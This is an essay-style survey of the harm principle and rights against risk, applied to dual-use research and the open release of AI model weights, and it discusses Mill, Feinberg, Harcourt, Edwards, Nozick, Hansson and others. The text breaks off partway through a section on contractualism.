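# Liberty and the risk of mass harm: the harm principle, dual-use knowledge and the open release of AI models

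## What the harm principle says and why dangerous knowledge is a hard case

The harm principle is a rule in political philosophy about when a society may force its members to do something, or to stop. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill published its best-known statement in 1859, and liberal thinkers have defended, amended and attacked it ever since. The principle is easiest to apply when one person directly injures another, and much harder to apply when someone discovers, publishes or builds something that a stranger might later use to kill many people. Nuclear physicists faced this difficulty in the first half of the twentieth century, and biologists who study dangerous pathogens faced it later. The people who build and regulate artificial intelligence now disagree about it.

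### Mill's rule

In *On Liberty*, Mill asked how much power society may rightly hold over the individual. He answered that people may use power over a competent adult, against that adult's will, only "to prevent harm to others". This power included the pressure of public opinion, which worried Mill as much as the criminal law did. A person's own good does not justify force, so friends may argue and plead with a man who is ruining his health, but they may not compel him. Mill excluded children and, in a passage that has aged badly, whole societies that he thought too "backward" for liberty. He defended liberty by its usefulness rather than by abstract rights, and he understood usefulness broadly, to include people's lasting interest in developing themselves.

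The harm principle depends on a distinction between two kinds of conduct. Self-regarding conduct affects only the person who acts, or affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. Other-regarding conduct affects the interests of people who have not consented. Mill gave each adult full authority over the self-regarding part of life, in which he included thought and feeling, tastes and plans, and association with willing others. He conceded that publishing affects other people, but he thought the freedom to publish was almost as important as the freedom to think, and in practice inseparable from it. His defense of publishing, the freedom that matters most to a scientist, therefore rests on this special argument.

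Critics objected early on that no such line exists, because almost everything a person does affects someone else. Mill had anticipated this objection. He argued that a man who drinks away his wages may deserve punishment for failing his family or his creditors, but not for drinking, while a policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment because he is neglecting his duty to the public. For Mill, liberty no longer protects conduct that causes definite damage to someone else, or "a definite risk of damage". In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, the philosopher Ben Saunders proposed basing the principle on whether the harm is non-consensual, instead of on this line.

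Consent matters a good deal in cases of mass harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, a boxer whose nose an opponent breaks in the ring is harmed but cannot fairly complain, because the boxer accepted the risk. The neighbours of a laboratory that handles a deadly virus have not accepted the risk. They are third parties, meaning people who bear a risk without having chosen it or taken part in the activity that creates it. If the virus spreads easily from person to person, nearly everyone alive is a third party to the laboratory's work.

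### Harm is necessary but not sufficient

Harm to others can justify interference, but it doesn't always. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives the example of competition. Someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession or succeeds in a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Society gives the losers no remedy, because people in general do better when everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about this sort of consequence. It intervenes only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

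The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill uses passages like this one to distinguish two views. Harm might be a conclusive reason for regulation, or a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The entry reads Mill as holding the second, weaker view. This complicates what he called "one very simple principle", because anyone who holds the weaker view needs a further standard to decide when harm is reason enough to regulate. For Mill, that standard was utility.

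Philosophers disagree about why the loser of a competition has no claim to protection. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, reads Mill as granting that the loser suffers harm and denying only that society would gain by preventing it. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's principle in four volumes on the limits of the criminal law, defined harm more narrowly, as a setback to a person's interests that results from someone else's wrongful act. By this definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains, a tennis professional who loses a match has suffered no harm, and neither has a shopkeeper who is driven out of business by a rival with a better product. Critics answer that the definition makes everything depend on whether the act was wrong, so the concept of harm becomes nearly redundant.

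The two accounts agree that mass killing, such as a deliberate epidemic, harms its victims. Feinberg's sense of "harm" is still more helpful for dangerous knowledge, because it focuses on whose act was wrongful. The attacker certainly wronged the victims, but it is disputed whether the scientist whose paper the attacker read also did.

### What makes dangerous knowledge a hard case

The harm principle is easy to apply to an assault, because the injury is certain, the person who caused it can be identified, and the act has no other use. Knowledge or tools that could enable mass harm differ from an assault in four ways.

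Dangerous knowledge is a hard case first because the harm is only possible. When a biologist publishes a worrying result, nobody has yet been harmed, and quite possibly nobody ever will be. Mill let society act on risk, but he never said how much risk was enough. The obvious solution is a sliding threshold, under which a graver harm justifies regulation at a lower probability, and Feinberg later worked out rules along these lines. But the decision then depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. A one-in-a-million chance of a hundred million deaths amounts to a hundred expected deaths, more than almost any crime causes. At one in a billion, the figure drops to a tenth of a death. No one can say in advance who will use a piece of theoretical knowledge, when, or for what, so honest estimates of the probability can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

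The deaths would also result from another person's free decision to misuse what was published, and readers of Mill have argued since the 1970s about what his principle implies in such cases. On a narrow reading, society may restrain people only to stop them from causing harm themselves. On a broad reading, it may restrain people whenever doing so prevents harm to others, whoever would cause it. The narrow reading makes it hard to justify restricting a careful scientist, while the broad one makes it easy, perhaps too easy, since restrictions on almost anybody might hinder some criminal.

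Mill's own judgments point both ways on whether the state may restrict people who only contribute to a harm that others cause. In evidence to a Royal Commission he objected to the Contagious Diseases Acts, which restricted prostitutes to check the spread of venereal disease, because it was the male clients who carried infection to people who had not consented to the risk. Yet in an 1868 letter he wanted stronger law against receivers of stolen goods because he thought professional thieves could not exist without them. Saunders concludes that Mill did not confine interference to the direct cause of a harm, though he may still have required that a person play some part in the chain of events. A scientist whose findings an attacker uses does play a part, even if innocently, whereas a receiver knows that the goods come from thieves.

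Dangerous knowledge can also have good uses. Mill noticed this about poisons, which both murderers and honest buyers want. Research offers harder examples, because the benefits can be as large as the dangers. Better brain imaging gives doctors new ways to diagnose disease, but it might also help interrogators read a suspect's mind without consent. Methods for synthesising genomes might let someone recreate the smallpox virus. Blocking a harmful use will usually block some good uses too, and patients who would have gained from a treatment that nobody developed cannot know what they lost.

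Lastly, the losses could be too large for anyone to compensate or reverse. Free societies handle most risky conduct, such as driving, by leaving people at liberty and then punishing them or making them pay if they do damage. This works only if the culprit has something to lose and the victims survive to collect, and after a pandemic neither might be true. Mill trusted free discussion because people can correct their mistakes through argument and experience, but some mistakes would leave very little time for that, or very few people to do it.

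The law can handle each of these features on its own. It fines speeding drivers who hit nobody, punishes people who receive stolen goods, and lets shops sell kitchen knives. It has trouble when a case combines a small and unknown probability of harm, an innocent supplier, real benefits and an almost unlimited loss.

### Dual use

Knowledge and tools are called dual-use when they serve good ends but people can also use them to cause serious harm. The term comes from export control, where it described goods with both civilian and military uses. European Union law still defines it that way, and adds items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, compared four definitions and found the legal one the most precise. Its weakness, Hähnel noted, is that it specifies which items are controlled without explaining what they have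 in common.

Earlier policy in the life sciences tried to stop the spread of technologies and materials. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, attention shifted in 2004 with the influential American report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which treated the nature of scientific research as the concern.

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) defined the resulting quandary as one in which someone must choose whether to pursue a project or policy that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge, that knowledge could be put to both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the person may go ahead. Journal editors and governments can face this choice as well as scientists. The condition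 about serious risk keeps the definition from being too broad, since a kitchen knife also has good and bad uses, but selling one doesn't normally raise a moral question.

The kind of thing that carries the danger also matters. Knowledge, in the narrow sense, is a fact or an explanation, such as the fact that a certain virus can pass between mammals through the air. Instructions are steps a person can follow to produce a result. A tool, such as a laboratory machine or a computer program, does part of the work itself. Materials are physical things, such as a pathogen sample or a quantity of uranium. The World Health Organization (WHO) likewise lists biological knowledge, materials and technologies separately when it warns against misuse.

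These things differ in how directly they can cause harm. Hähnel observes that nuclear material is dangerous in itself, even before it reaches the wrong hands. A scientific paper endangers people only if other conditions hold, including that a malicious reader can act on it. Such a reader may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working alongside those who already have it and that is hard to write down. Someone could have a complete description of an experiment and still fail for years to carry it out.

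Knowledge is harder to control than materials or machines. A government can count and guard materials and license the sale of machines, but a printed fact costs almost nothing to copy, and no authority can recover all the copies.

An AI model fits these categories badly because it can be copied as easily as a text, yet it does work for whoever runs it, as a machine does. A modern language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored as a file. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can filter customers' requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot filter requests to downloaded copies, because those requests never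 pass through the developer's machines. Nor can the developer recall the copies, which keep working even if the download page is taken down. Users can also train a copy further and so remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

### Where people part

There are four competing positions on cases like these. Some people stay within the harm principle and hold that society should weigh the size and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct. Others hold that third parties have a right not to be exposed to serious danger without their consent, even when the total benefit is large. Defenders of free knowledge hold that open inquiry does more good than secrecy and often makes people safer, and they distrust any authority with the power to suppress findings. Advocates of restriction in advance answer that some results are so dangerous that society has to stop them before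 they appear, since punishment afterwards would come too late.

People disagree about whether to treat a set of instructions as speech, with a claim to the strong protection that free societies give to opinions, or as a tool, which those societies may regulate more as they regulate explosives. They also disagree about how much responsibility falls on the person who supplied the means when someone else chose to do the harm, and about the factual question of how much a given paper or model adds to what an attacker could already find and do without it. All of these judgments are uncertain, but the scientist or company holding the result, the wider profession, or the state still has to make them.

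## Weighing risk against liberty: Mill and Feinberg

Applying the harm principle to dangerous research means extending it from harm to risk, because the research has hurt nobody when the decision is made. The case for doing so is strong. Suppose two drunk men drive down the same street at the same speed. One kills a child, and the other gets home safely because no child was in the road. Both men did the same thing, and only luck made the outcomes differ. A society that could act only on harm would have to let both men drive and then punish the unlucky one. But Mill's principle allows society to prevent harm, and prevention always involves probabilities, since even a man who fires into a crowd might miss. If society may stop the gunman, it may act on risk, and the remaining question is how likely and how grave a harm must be before it does.

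Mill wrote that only "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference. A century later Feinberg (1978), in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, thought it virtually beyond controversy that the need to prevent harm, or "the unreasonable risk of harm", to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. The word "unreasonable" is essential because people put each other at risk whenever they drive to work, light a stove or visit a friend while coming down with a cold, and a rule against all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. Mill and Feinberg had different ways of separating the risks society may forbid from those it must tolerate.

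### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill's most detailed discussion of a dangerous product concerns poisons, which his contemporaries bought to kill rats and occasionally to commit murder. He thought restrictions on poisons would infringe the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's, because the case for leaving sellers alone rested on the separate economic argument for free trade.

He then granted that governments may take precautions against crime before anyone commits it, but he thought this power was far easier to abuse than the power to punish. Almost any legitimate freedom, he wrote, can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier. Kitchen knives, road maps and chemistry lessons do help some criminals, so a government that could restrict whatever helps criminals could restrict nearly everything.

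Mill allowed anyone, official or private citizen, to intervene on seeing somebody "evidently preparing to commit a crime". The sale of poison is a harder case because the seller usually sees no such preparation. If people bought poisons only to commit murder, he said, it would be right to ban their manufacture and sale. But honest buyers want them too, and any restriction would also affect those buyers.

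Mill argued that if a man is about to walk onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If a fall is only possible, not certain, the bystander should warn him and then let him decide, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The decision is his only when the risk is his alone. If the bridge might collapse onto people below, his willingness to take the risk does not settle whether he may cross.

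Mill applied the same reasoning to three ways of regulating poisons:

- **Labels.** The law may require a warning on the bottle, because no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous.
- **Medical certificates.** The law should not demand one for every sale, because that would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate purposes.
- **A register.** The law may require the seller to write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. When the buyer has no prescription, it may also require a witness.

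Mill took his name for the register, "preappointed evidence", from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The idea came from contracts, where the law requires signatures and witnesses in advance to provide proof if a dispute arises. Mill thought a register would hardly hinder an honest buyer but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection. The British Parliament had already passed a similar rule for arsenic in 1851.

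In the same chapter, Mill went further with people who had given specific grounds for concern. He opposed punishing ordinary drunkenness, but he would have placed a special legal restriction on anyone already convicted of violence while drunk. He would also have let only people of known good conduct sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and withdrawn the licence of a keeper whose house became a meeting place for criminals.

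A register deters poisoners through fear of being caught, so it does little against someone who expects to die in the attack or does not care about capture. It also requires a seller, a buyer and a quantity of something that cannot be copied. The developer of an open-weight AI model, for example, can at most record who downloaded the first copies.

Mill's objection to certificates also depended on the stakes. He was thinking of a poison that kills a few people at a time, and he weighed those deaths against the trouble and expense for everyone else. If one bottle could kill a city, the same comparison would favour requiring a certificate, or perhaps something stricter. Mill did not explain how to make this comparison when the stakes change.

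### Feinberg's rules for risk

In *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1984) started from a definition of harm as a wrongful setback to interests. This definition excludes setbacks to which the injured person consented and the rare wrongs that set back nobody's interests, as Feinberg (1986) explained when summarising the book in *Harm to Self*.

Mill held that preventing harm was the only purpose that could justify compulsion. Feinberg considered it one good reason for a criminal law, but he also accepted laws against serious offence.

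Feinberg admitted that the harm principle is too vague to tell legislators what to do about minor harms, moderately probable harms, or harms that they can prevent only by harming someone else. He therefore added "mediating maxims". Under the maxims about risk, the graver a harm is, the less likely it has to be before the law may step in, and vice versa. Gravity and probability together determine the size of the risk, which legislators then compare with the value of the conduct to the person who acts and to everyone else. The more valuable the conduct, the more reasonable a given risk is and the weaker the case for a ban. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would have tolerated risk until the danger was plain and close at hand.

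The American judge Learned Hand had put a similar idea into algebra in a 1947 negligence case. A person should take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss. Each factor counts in the same direction under Feinberg's rules, but he gave no numbers. He distrusted what he called "spurious formulas", and wrote that legislators must in the end compare interests using their "own fallible judgment". To guide that judgment, he proposed asking how vital each interest is to the person who has it, how far other private and public interests reinforce it, and what its moral quality is.

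Feinberg treated liberty as one of the interests to be weighed, and gave more weight to liberties that open up more options. This favours scientific research, since one finding can make many other things possible. It also favours protecting the people an epidemic would kill, because death would take away all their options.

Two of Feinberg's other categories fit dangerous knowledge well. Aggregative harms come from activities, such as owning guns, in which most individual instances are harmless but general permission increases the total harm. Accumulative harms come from acts that are harmless until enough people perform them. In both cases a blanket ban would stop harmless and useful acts along with harmful ones. Licensing is a compromise between a ban and general permission, though Feinberg warned that it often has severe difficulties of its own.

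Feinberg wrote his rules with familiar dangers in mind. When he discussed in *Harm to Self* how carefully to check that people really mean to endanger themselves, he gave 20 percent as an example of a "real but low" probability and 50 percent as an example of a high one. The probabilities in arguments about engineered pandemics are often thousands or millions of times smaller. In the same discussion, he argued that irrevocable harms call for more care than reparable harms of similar size, because nobody can correct a mistake about them. That reasoning applies at least as strongly when the people at risk have not chosen the risk.

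### Ten expected deaths

Suppose one project has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 10 million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected number of deaths, which is 10 in both cases:

- 0.1 × 100 = 10
- 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10

If only expected deaths mattered, and the projects were equally valuable, society should be equally willing to restrict them. There are several reasons to doubt this, and they don't all favour the same project.

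The first project's probability is much easier to check. If twenty similar projects go ahead independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 88 percent, so people will soon discover a mistaken estimate. Twenty projects of the second kind will almost certainly pass without incident whether the true probability of disaster is one in a million or one in a thousand. The public can therefore learn a good deal about the first danger from a long run of safe years, but very little about the second.

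Uncertainty about the second estimate can increase the expected harm, so it isn't by itself a reason to discount the estimate. Suppose the experts are 99 percent confident in the one-in-a-million figure and think there is a 1 percent chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths then rises from 10 to about 110. The expected harm from the first project has much less room to rise, because the project would kill 100 people even if disaster were certain.

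Ten million deaths in one event may also be worse than the same number spread over many small accidents, because hospitals, food supplies and governments could fail together. Small risks also add up when many people take them. If 10,000 laboratories each ran an independent one-in-a-million risk every year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 percent a year and about 39 percent over fifty years. Almost none of the laboratories would ever hurt anyone, but permitting them all would raise the total danger, as gun ownership does in Feinberg's account of aggregative harms.

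So two projects with equal expected deaths deserve equal concern, but not necessarily the same restriction. The obvious response to the first is to make it safer or stop it. For the second, it makes more sense to require modest precautions of everyone who does similar work, because banning a million projects to prevent one disaster would also lose any benefits from the other 999,999.

The method breaks down at still smaller probabilities. A 1 in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 expected deaths. Nobody can show that a student who enrols in a microbiology course has less than a 1 in a billion chance of one day starting a pandemic that kills everyone. If the chance is 1 in a billion, teaching the student causes 8 expected deaths, and teaching a million students a year causes 8 million, more than a tenth of all the deaths in the world in a normal year. The same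 reasoning would apply to libraries, chemistry sets and the internet.

The number of possible deaths is enormous, but the probability is little more than a guess. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance gives 8 expected deaths and a one-in-a-trillion chance gives 0.008. No method of estimation can tell these probabilities apart for an unprecedented event, so people can choose whichever one supports their preference for banning or allowing the course.

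The same guesswork can also support the opposite conclusion, because the student might stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and nobody can show that this chance is below one in a billion either. People can therefore use tiny, unsupported probabilities of catastrophe to justify restricting almost anything, but only if they ignore similar probabilities that the restriction would keep someone from preventing a catastrophe.

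### Harm arguments for almost any ban

In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt (1999) argued that something like this had already happened in American politics. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Mayor Richard Daley defended the votes by citing home values, children and quality of life, and denied that anyone was trying to impose prohibition. In New York, Mayor Rudolph Giuliani justified a crackdown on graffiti, begging and public drinking by arguing that disorder leads to murder and robbery. Campaigners against pornography, prostitution and drugs made similar claims. Harcourt wrote that a generation earlier, people had used the harm principle to argue against such laws.

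The Chicago votes would have dismayed Mill, who thought that limiting the number of beer houses to make drink harder to get treated working people as children. In Harcourt's account, the harm principle used to work as a threshold, and the law had to leave alone any activity that harmed nobody else. Once people can find some non-trivial harm in almost every activity, the threshold rules out very little legal interference, and the principle provides no way to compare harms.

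Harcourt did not think it was enough to keep the principle and examine the evidence more strictly, though he had done some of this himself by rerunning a well-known study that linked disorder to crime. He argued that Mill, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and Feinberg had kept the principle within limits only by relying on further values: self-development in Mill, the relief of suffering in Hart, and consistency and equal treatment in Feinberg. In his view, these values determined which harms counted.

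This criticism is largely right about the threshold, and arguments about dangerous knowledge illustrate it even better than Chicago's bars do. Nearly every advance in biology carries some risk of mass harm, so the mere presence of risk can't determine what to restrict. The evidence is also harder to examine, because researchers can compare crime rates in streets with and without bars but have no comparable record of engineered pandemics. Harcourt's argument is less effective against Feinberg's rules, which never depended on a simple threshold. It does show that anyone who uses them must state how much weight each interest gets.

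The philosopher Nils Holtug (2002) made a more sweeping objection in *The harm principle*. If any negative effect on a person counts as harm, the principle protects hardly any liberty, so its defenders need a narrower definition. Holtug considered definitions based on welfare and definitions that include a moral judgment, like Feinberg's, and concluded that none produced a plausible principle. More recently, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi addressed the same difficulty in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, calling it a "scope problem". The definition must be narrow enough to protect basic freedoms such as speech and movement, yet wide enough to cover what the law ought to prevent.

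Every plausible definition counts mass killing as harm, so Holtug's objection matters here mainly for the scientist who publishes a dangerous result. To decide whether the scientist harms the eventual victims in Feinberg's sense, one must first know whether the scientist was entitled to expose them to the risk, and the harm principle is supposed to help answer that question.

### Which harm principle?

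Some of these objections depend on treating the harm principle as a single rule. In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards argued that there are several, and that critics often refute one and believe they have refuted them all. He distinguished principles that make harm a necessary condition for a criminal law from principles, like Feinberg's, that treat it as one good reason among others. He also distinguished three ways in which harm might figure in a harm principle, which give different tests for a law against publishing a dangerous paper.

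| Version | What has to be true | What to ask about the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The law will probably prevent harm | Would suppressing it stop an attacker, who might find the result elsewhere? |
| Act-centred | The conduct is harmful or, in one variant, creates an unjustified risk of harm | Does publishing it create a risk that its benefits fail to justify? |
| Purposive | The lawmakers aim to prevent harm | Are officials trying to protect the public, or to hide something embarrassing? |

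Edwards classed Mill's rule as purposive and Feinberg's as instrumental. The difference matters in practice. Publishing a paper might create a real risk that a ban would not reduce, because the same result is about to appear in another country. Officials might also sincerely want to prevent harm but pass a law that fails to do so. Duff and Marshall (2015) likewise distinguish two harm principles that people confuse in debates about criminal law, though they see no need to choose between them.

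Edwards defended the instrumental version as a necessary condition and addressed the complaint that it would permit too much. A ban on picking daisies would probably prevent a few back injuries and allergic reactions, so a principle that required only that a law prevent some harm would allow it. He therefore added two conditions. The first is that no other way of preventing the harm is morally better, all things considered. This condition compares the good and bad effects of each option, so a criminal law can meet it even when an alternative exists. If the alternative were sending part of the population to a gulag, the criminal law would still be the better choice. The second is that the harm the law does must not be out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

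The law itself can do a lot of harm. Edwards pointed out that people who fear prosecution often avoid lawful conduct close to what the law forbids. A virologist might abandon a vaccine project because it resembles a prohibited experiment. Edwards also suggested that it may be worse for the state to inflict harm than to fail to prevent it, though some philosophers deny that this holds for states. If it does, a law that prevented slightly more harm than it caused could still be unjustified.

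Critics of the harm principle often cite the case of an intruder who naps in a stranger's bed and leaves without a trace. Edwards points out that the chance of such an intrusion ending in violence may be very small, but creating that risk can still be unjustifiable when the possible harm is great and there is little or no reason for the act. A small risk can therefore justify a law against a pointless act even when the same risk would not justify a law against a useful one.

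### Evidence, means and value

The replies to these objections suggest how a defender of Mill and Feinberg can keep tiny probabilities from justifying every ban. A probability should count only so far as there is evidence for it. That evidence can be about each step that would have to happen, so it need not include a record of past disasters, which would come too late. Suppose a result could lead to mass deaths only if someone with murderous intentions took it up (1 chance in 10), had the skill to use it (1 in 1,000) and then carried out the attack successfully (1 in 100). If each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the overall chance is one in a million. Unlike the microbiology student's one in a billion, this estimate is built from separate figures that critics can examine, and better information about attackers' skills would change the second one.

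The more a restriction limits liberty, the more evidence it should require. A labelling or registration rule restricts honest users only slightly, so a plausible danger may be enough to justify it. A ban on a whole line of research needs much stronger evidence. Supporters of the precautionary principle, which allows action against grave threats before the science is settled, would ask for less evidence than this when the possible loss is irreversible.

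There are also usually options between a ban and complete freedom. Suppose that publishing a finding in full would save 30 lives through better treatments and cause 10 expected deaths from misuse, a net gain of 20 lives over suppression. If sharing the finding only with registered researchers would save 24 lives and cause 1 expected death, the net gain would be 23 lives. The case for full publication then fails, even though it does more good than harm, because it should be compared with restricted sharing as well as suppression. It would save 6 more lives than restricted sharing but cause 9 more expected deaths.

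Registered sharing is the modern counterpart of Mill's poison book and has the same weakness. It helps only while the recipients keep the finding to themselves. If one of them posts it online, the calculation must include the 9 extra deaths again. When no intermediate measure will work, society has to choose between suppression and full release, and an error in either direction does more harm.

The value of an act has to include its uncertain benefits, judged by the same standard of evidence as its risks. A researcher who dismisses a one-in-a-million danger as speculation cannot count a one-in-a-million cure at full weight. Research with a specific and likely medical use has a much stronger claim than research whose only defence is that knowledge sometimes turns out to be useful.

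Even with good evidence, the totals don't show who gains and who loses. The 30 people the treatment saves might live in rich countries with good hospitals, while the 10 who die might live where there are none, and might never have heard of the research. Adding the lives together treats a benefit to the first group as if it could make up for the deaths in the second.

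## A right not to be exposed to risk

The people without hospitals can object to the research even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, because nobody asked them. Many philosophers think they have a right not to be put in danger by others, whatever the balance.

A right not to be exposed to risk goes further than a right not to be harmed. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Arguably the sleeper has suffered no harm in Feinberg's sense, because none of their interests has been set back. Yet a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop the man, a court could punish him, and no amount of pleasure would justify what he did. Smith takes these as signs that the man infringed a right. Philosophers call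 an act that raises the chance of harm to someone else a risk imposition, whether or not the harm follows.

Some philosophers reply that the risk is itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) reconstructs Stephen Perry's argument against this view. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work will fall ill because of a constitutional trait. Each man either has the trait or lacks it, so the 25 percent risk reflects what other people don't know about him and does not itself injure him. Perry still thinks that exposing him to the toxin can infringe his rights, because a person has an interest in the safety of his basic interests as well as in those interests themselves.

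### The problem of paralysis

An absolute right against risk, like a law against all risks, would make ordinary life impossible, since even making toast slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two solutions. Defenders of the right can say that it covers only risks above some threshold, or that it covers every risk but is not absolute, so people may sometimes infringe it if they compensate those they endanger. Holm found serious practical problems with both, and thought paralysis looked fatal to the right unless someone could explain where the threshold lies.

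The American philosopher Robert Nozick had already shown why that is hard. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered forbidding acts whose expected harm exceeds a limit. People who believe in natural rights usually hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, but a limit above a penny would permit small thefts. A limit of a penny would forbid most car journeys, as well as any act that imposes a one-in-a-million chance of losing something worth more than 10,000 dollars. Nozick saw no principled way to set the limit.

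A threshold also gives bad results in particular cases. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. A man picks a gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at someone who is asleep. He imposes a risk of 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but his act is still wrong. Or suppose a landowner can dump a toxic chemical either into a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or into a river, where a million people downstream would each face a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's rights, even though dumping it in the river is far more likely to harm someone (about 63 percent, compared with 0.1 percent).

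The philosopher David McCarthy therefore kept the right against all risks and let good reasons override it. This handles the river case, where the landowner would infringe a million rights instead of one. But it also means that a man making toast infringes his neighbour's rights for the sake of breakfast, which makes rights look trivial. McCarthy argued that making toast is permissible and firing one of the 100,000 revolvers is not because the gunman intends to impose a risk. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken, and who will get a slice of toast from a third party if he fires one of the revolvers at his neighbour. This man intends only to get toast, not to impose a risk, yet he is hardly better than the original gunman.

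Smith's own solution is to change what "risk" means. A risk can be high because the bad outcome is probable, or because it would be a normal result of the act, meaning that it would need no special explanation. If the revolver kills the sleeper, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere, just as some set of numbers has to win the lottery. If making toast starts a fire that kills the neighbour, people will want to know about the wiring, the smoke alarm and why nobody put the fire out. Smith proposes that people have a right against risks that are high in the second sense. This right forbids Russian roulette with any number of revolvers but permits making toast.

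This answers the puzzle elegantly, but it protects people poorly against the dangers that matter here. Smith supposes that the river has a high fence and penalties for trespass, so that a victim would have had to climb in. Dumping the chemical might then infringe nobody's rights, even if the chance that someone gets hurt is about 63 percent. Similarly, a virus could escape from a well-run laboratory only if several barriers failed, and investigators would have a lot to explain, so the risk is abnormal however many people might die. Smith allows that a person could also have a right against probable harms, but that brings back the threshold.

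### Forbidding a risky act and paying for the ban

Nozick considered an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Banning him from driving takes away something that nearly everyone else enjoys. Nozick thought other people may forbid him to drive, but since they gain the security, they must compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. He called this the principle of compensation. It applies when a ban on an act that only might harm others leaves a person at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation.

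The duty to compensate does not cover everyone who loses by a ban. A man whom the police stop from playing Russian roulette on others gets no compensation, and neither does a manufacturer who must give up an especially dangerous process but can earn a good living in other ways. By the same test, a virologist who had to drop one experiment but kept a laboratory and a salary would have no claim, though one who lost the only career open to them might.

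An obvious objection is that people who have the right to forbid an activity owe nothing for forbidding it, and people who lack that right should not forbid it. Nozick replied that people may have a right to forbid an activity only if they compensate those they stop from doing it.

The condition is a check on the guesswork in the previous section, where a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe could justify closing microbiology courses. If a ban benefits the public less than it harms the people it restricts, Nozick expected that the public would be unable or unwilling to compensate them, and the ban would lapse. However, the check depends on how accurately the public estimates the danger. And when billions of people each gain a little safety, each has a reason to let the others pay.

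Libertarians have doubted that Nozick was entitled to any of this. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick started from natural rights and then, without saying so, worked with a restricted version of them.

### A fair system of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) calls the right not to be exposed to risk a prima facie right, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it. He tries to work out when it can be overridden by revising a series of simpler rules to fix their flaws.

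If any larger benefit could justify a risk, a factory could endanger its neighbours to enrich people in another city. But requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would let a single pedestrian stop all the traffic in Stockholm, because strangers' car journeys do nothing for her. It helps to look at the whole arrangement, in which other people may drive near her and she may drive near them. The risks and benefits exchanged need not be of the same kind. A woman who lives beside one factory may buy the products of another, whose neighbours buy from the first.

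But a society could also give its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members did only slightly better than they would outside society. Because they would still benefit, Hansson adds a requirement of fairness. Nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that ...".

Hansson is willing to accept more deaths to respect such claims. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the manager vents the gas. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman.

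Under Hansson's rule, people in poor countries who share the danger of a pandemic experiment should also get any vaccine it produces. The rule is much less clear about whether the experiment may go ahead, because that depends on what counts as the system. Almost any experiment would pass if the system is modern science as a whole, which has benefited nearly everyone alive, but almost none would pass if it is a single laboratory, which benefits few of the people it endangers. Hansson offers the rule as a preliminary proposal that needs more detail, and most of all it needs a way to decide what counts as the system.

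### Could each person accept it?

Contractualists test an act by asking whether it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed this version of the theory, required every objection to come from the standpoint of a single person. On this view, it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs and they may not add theirs together.

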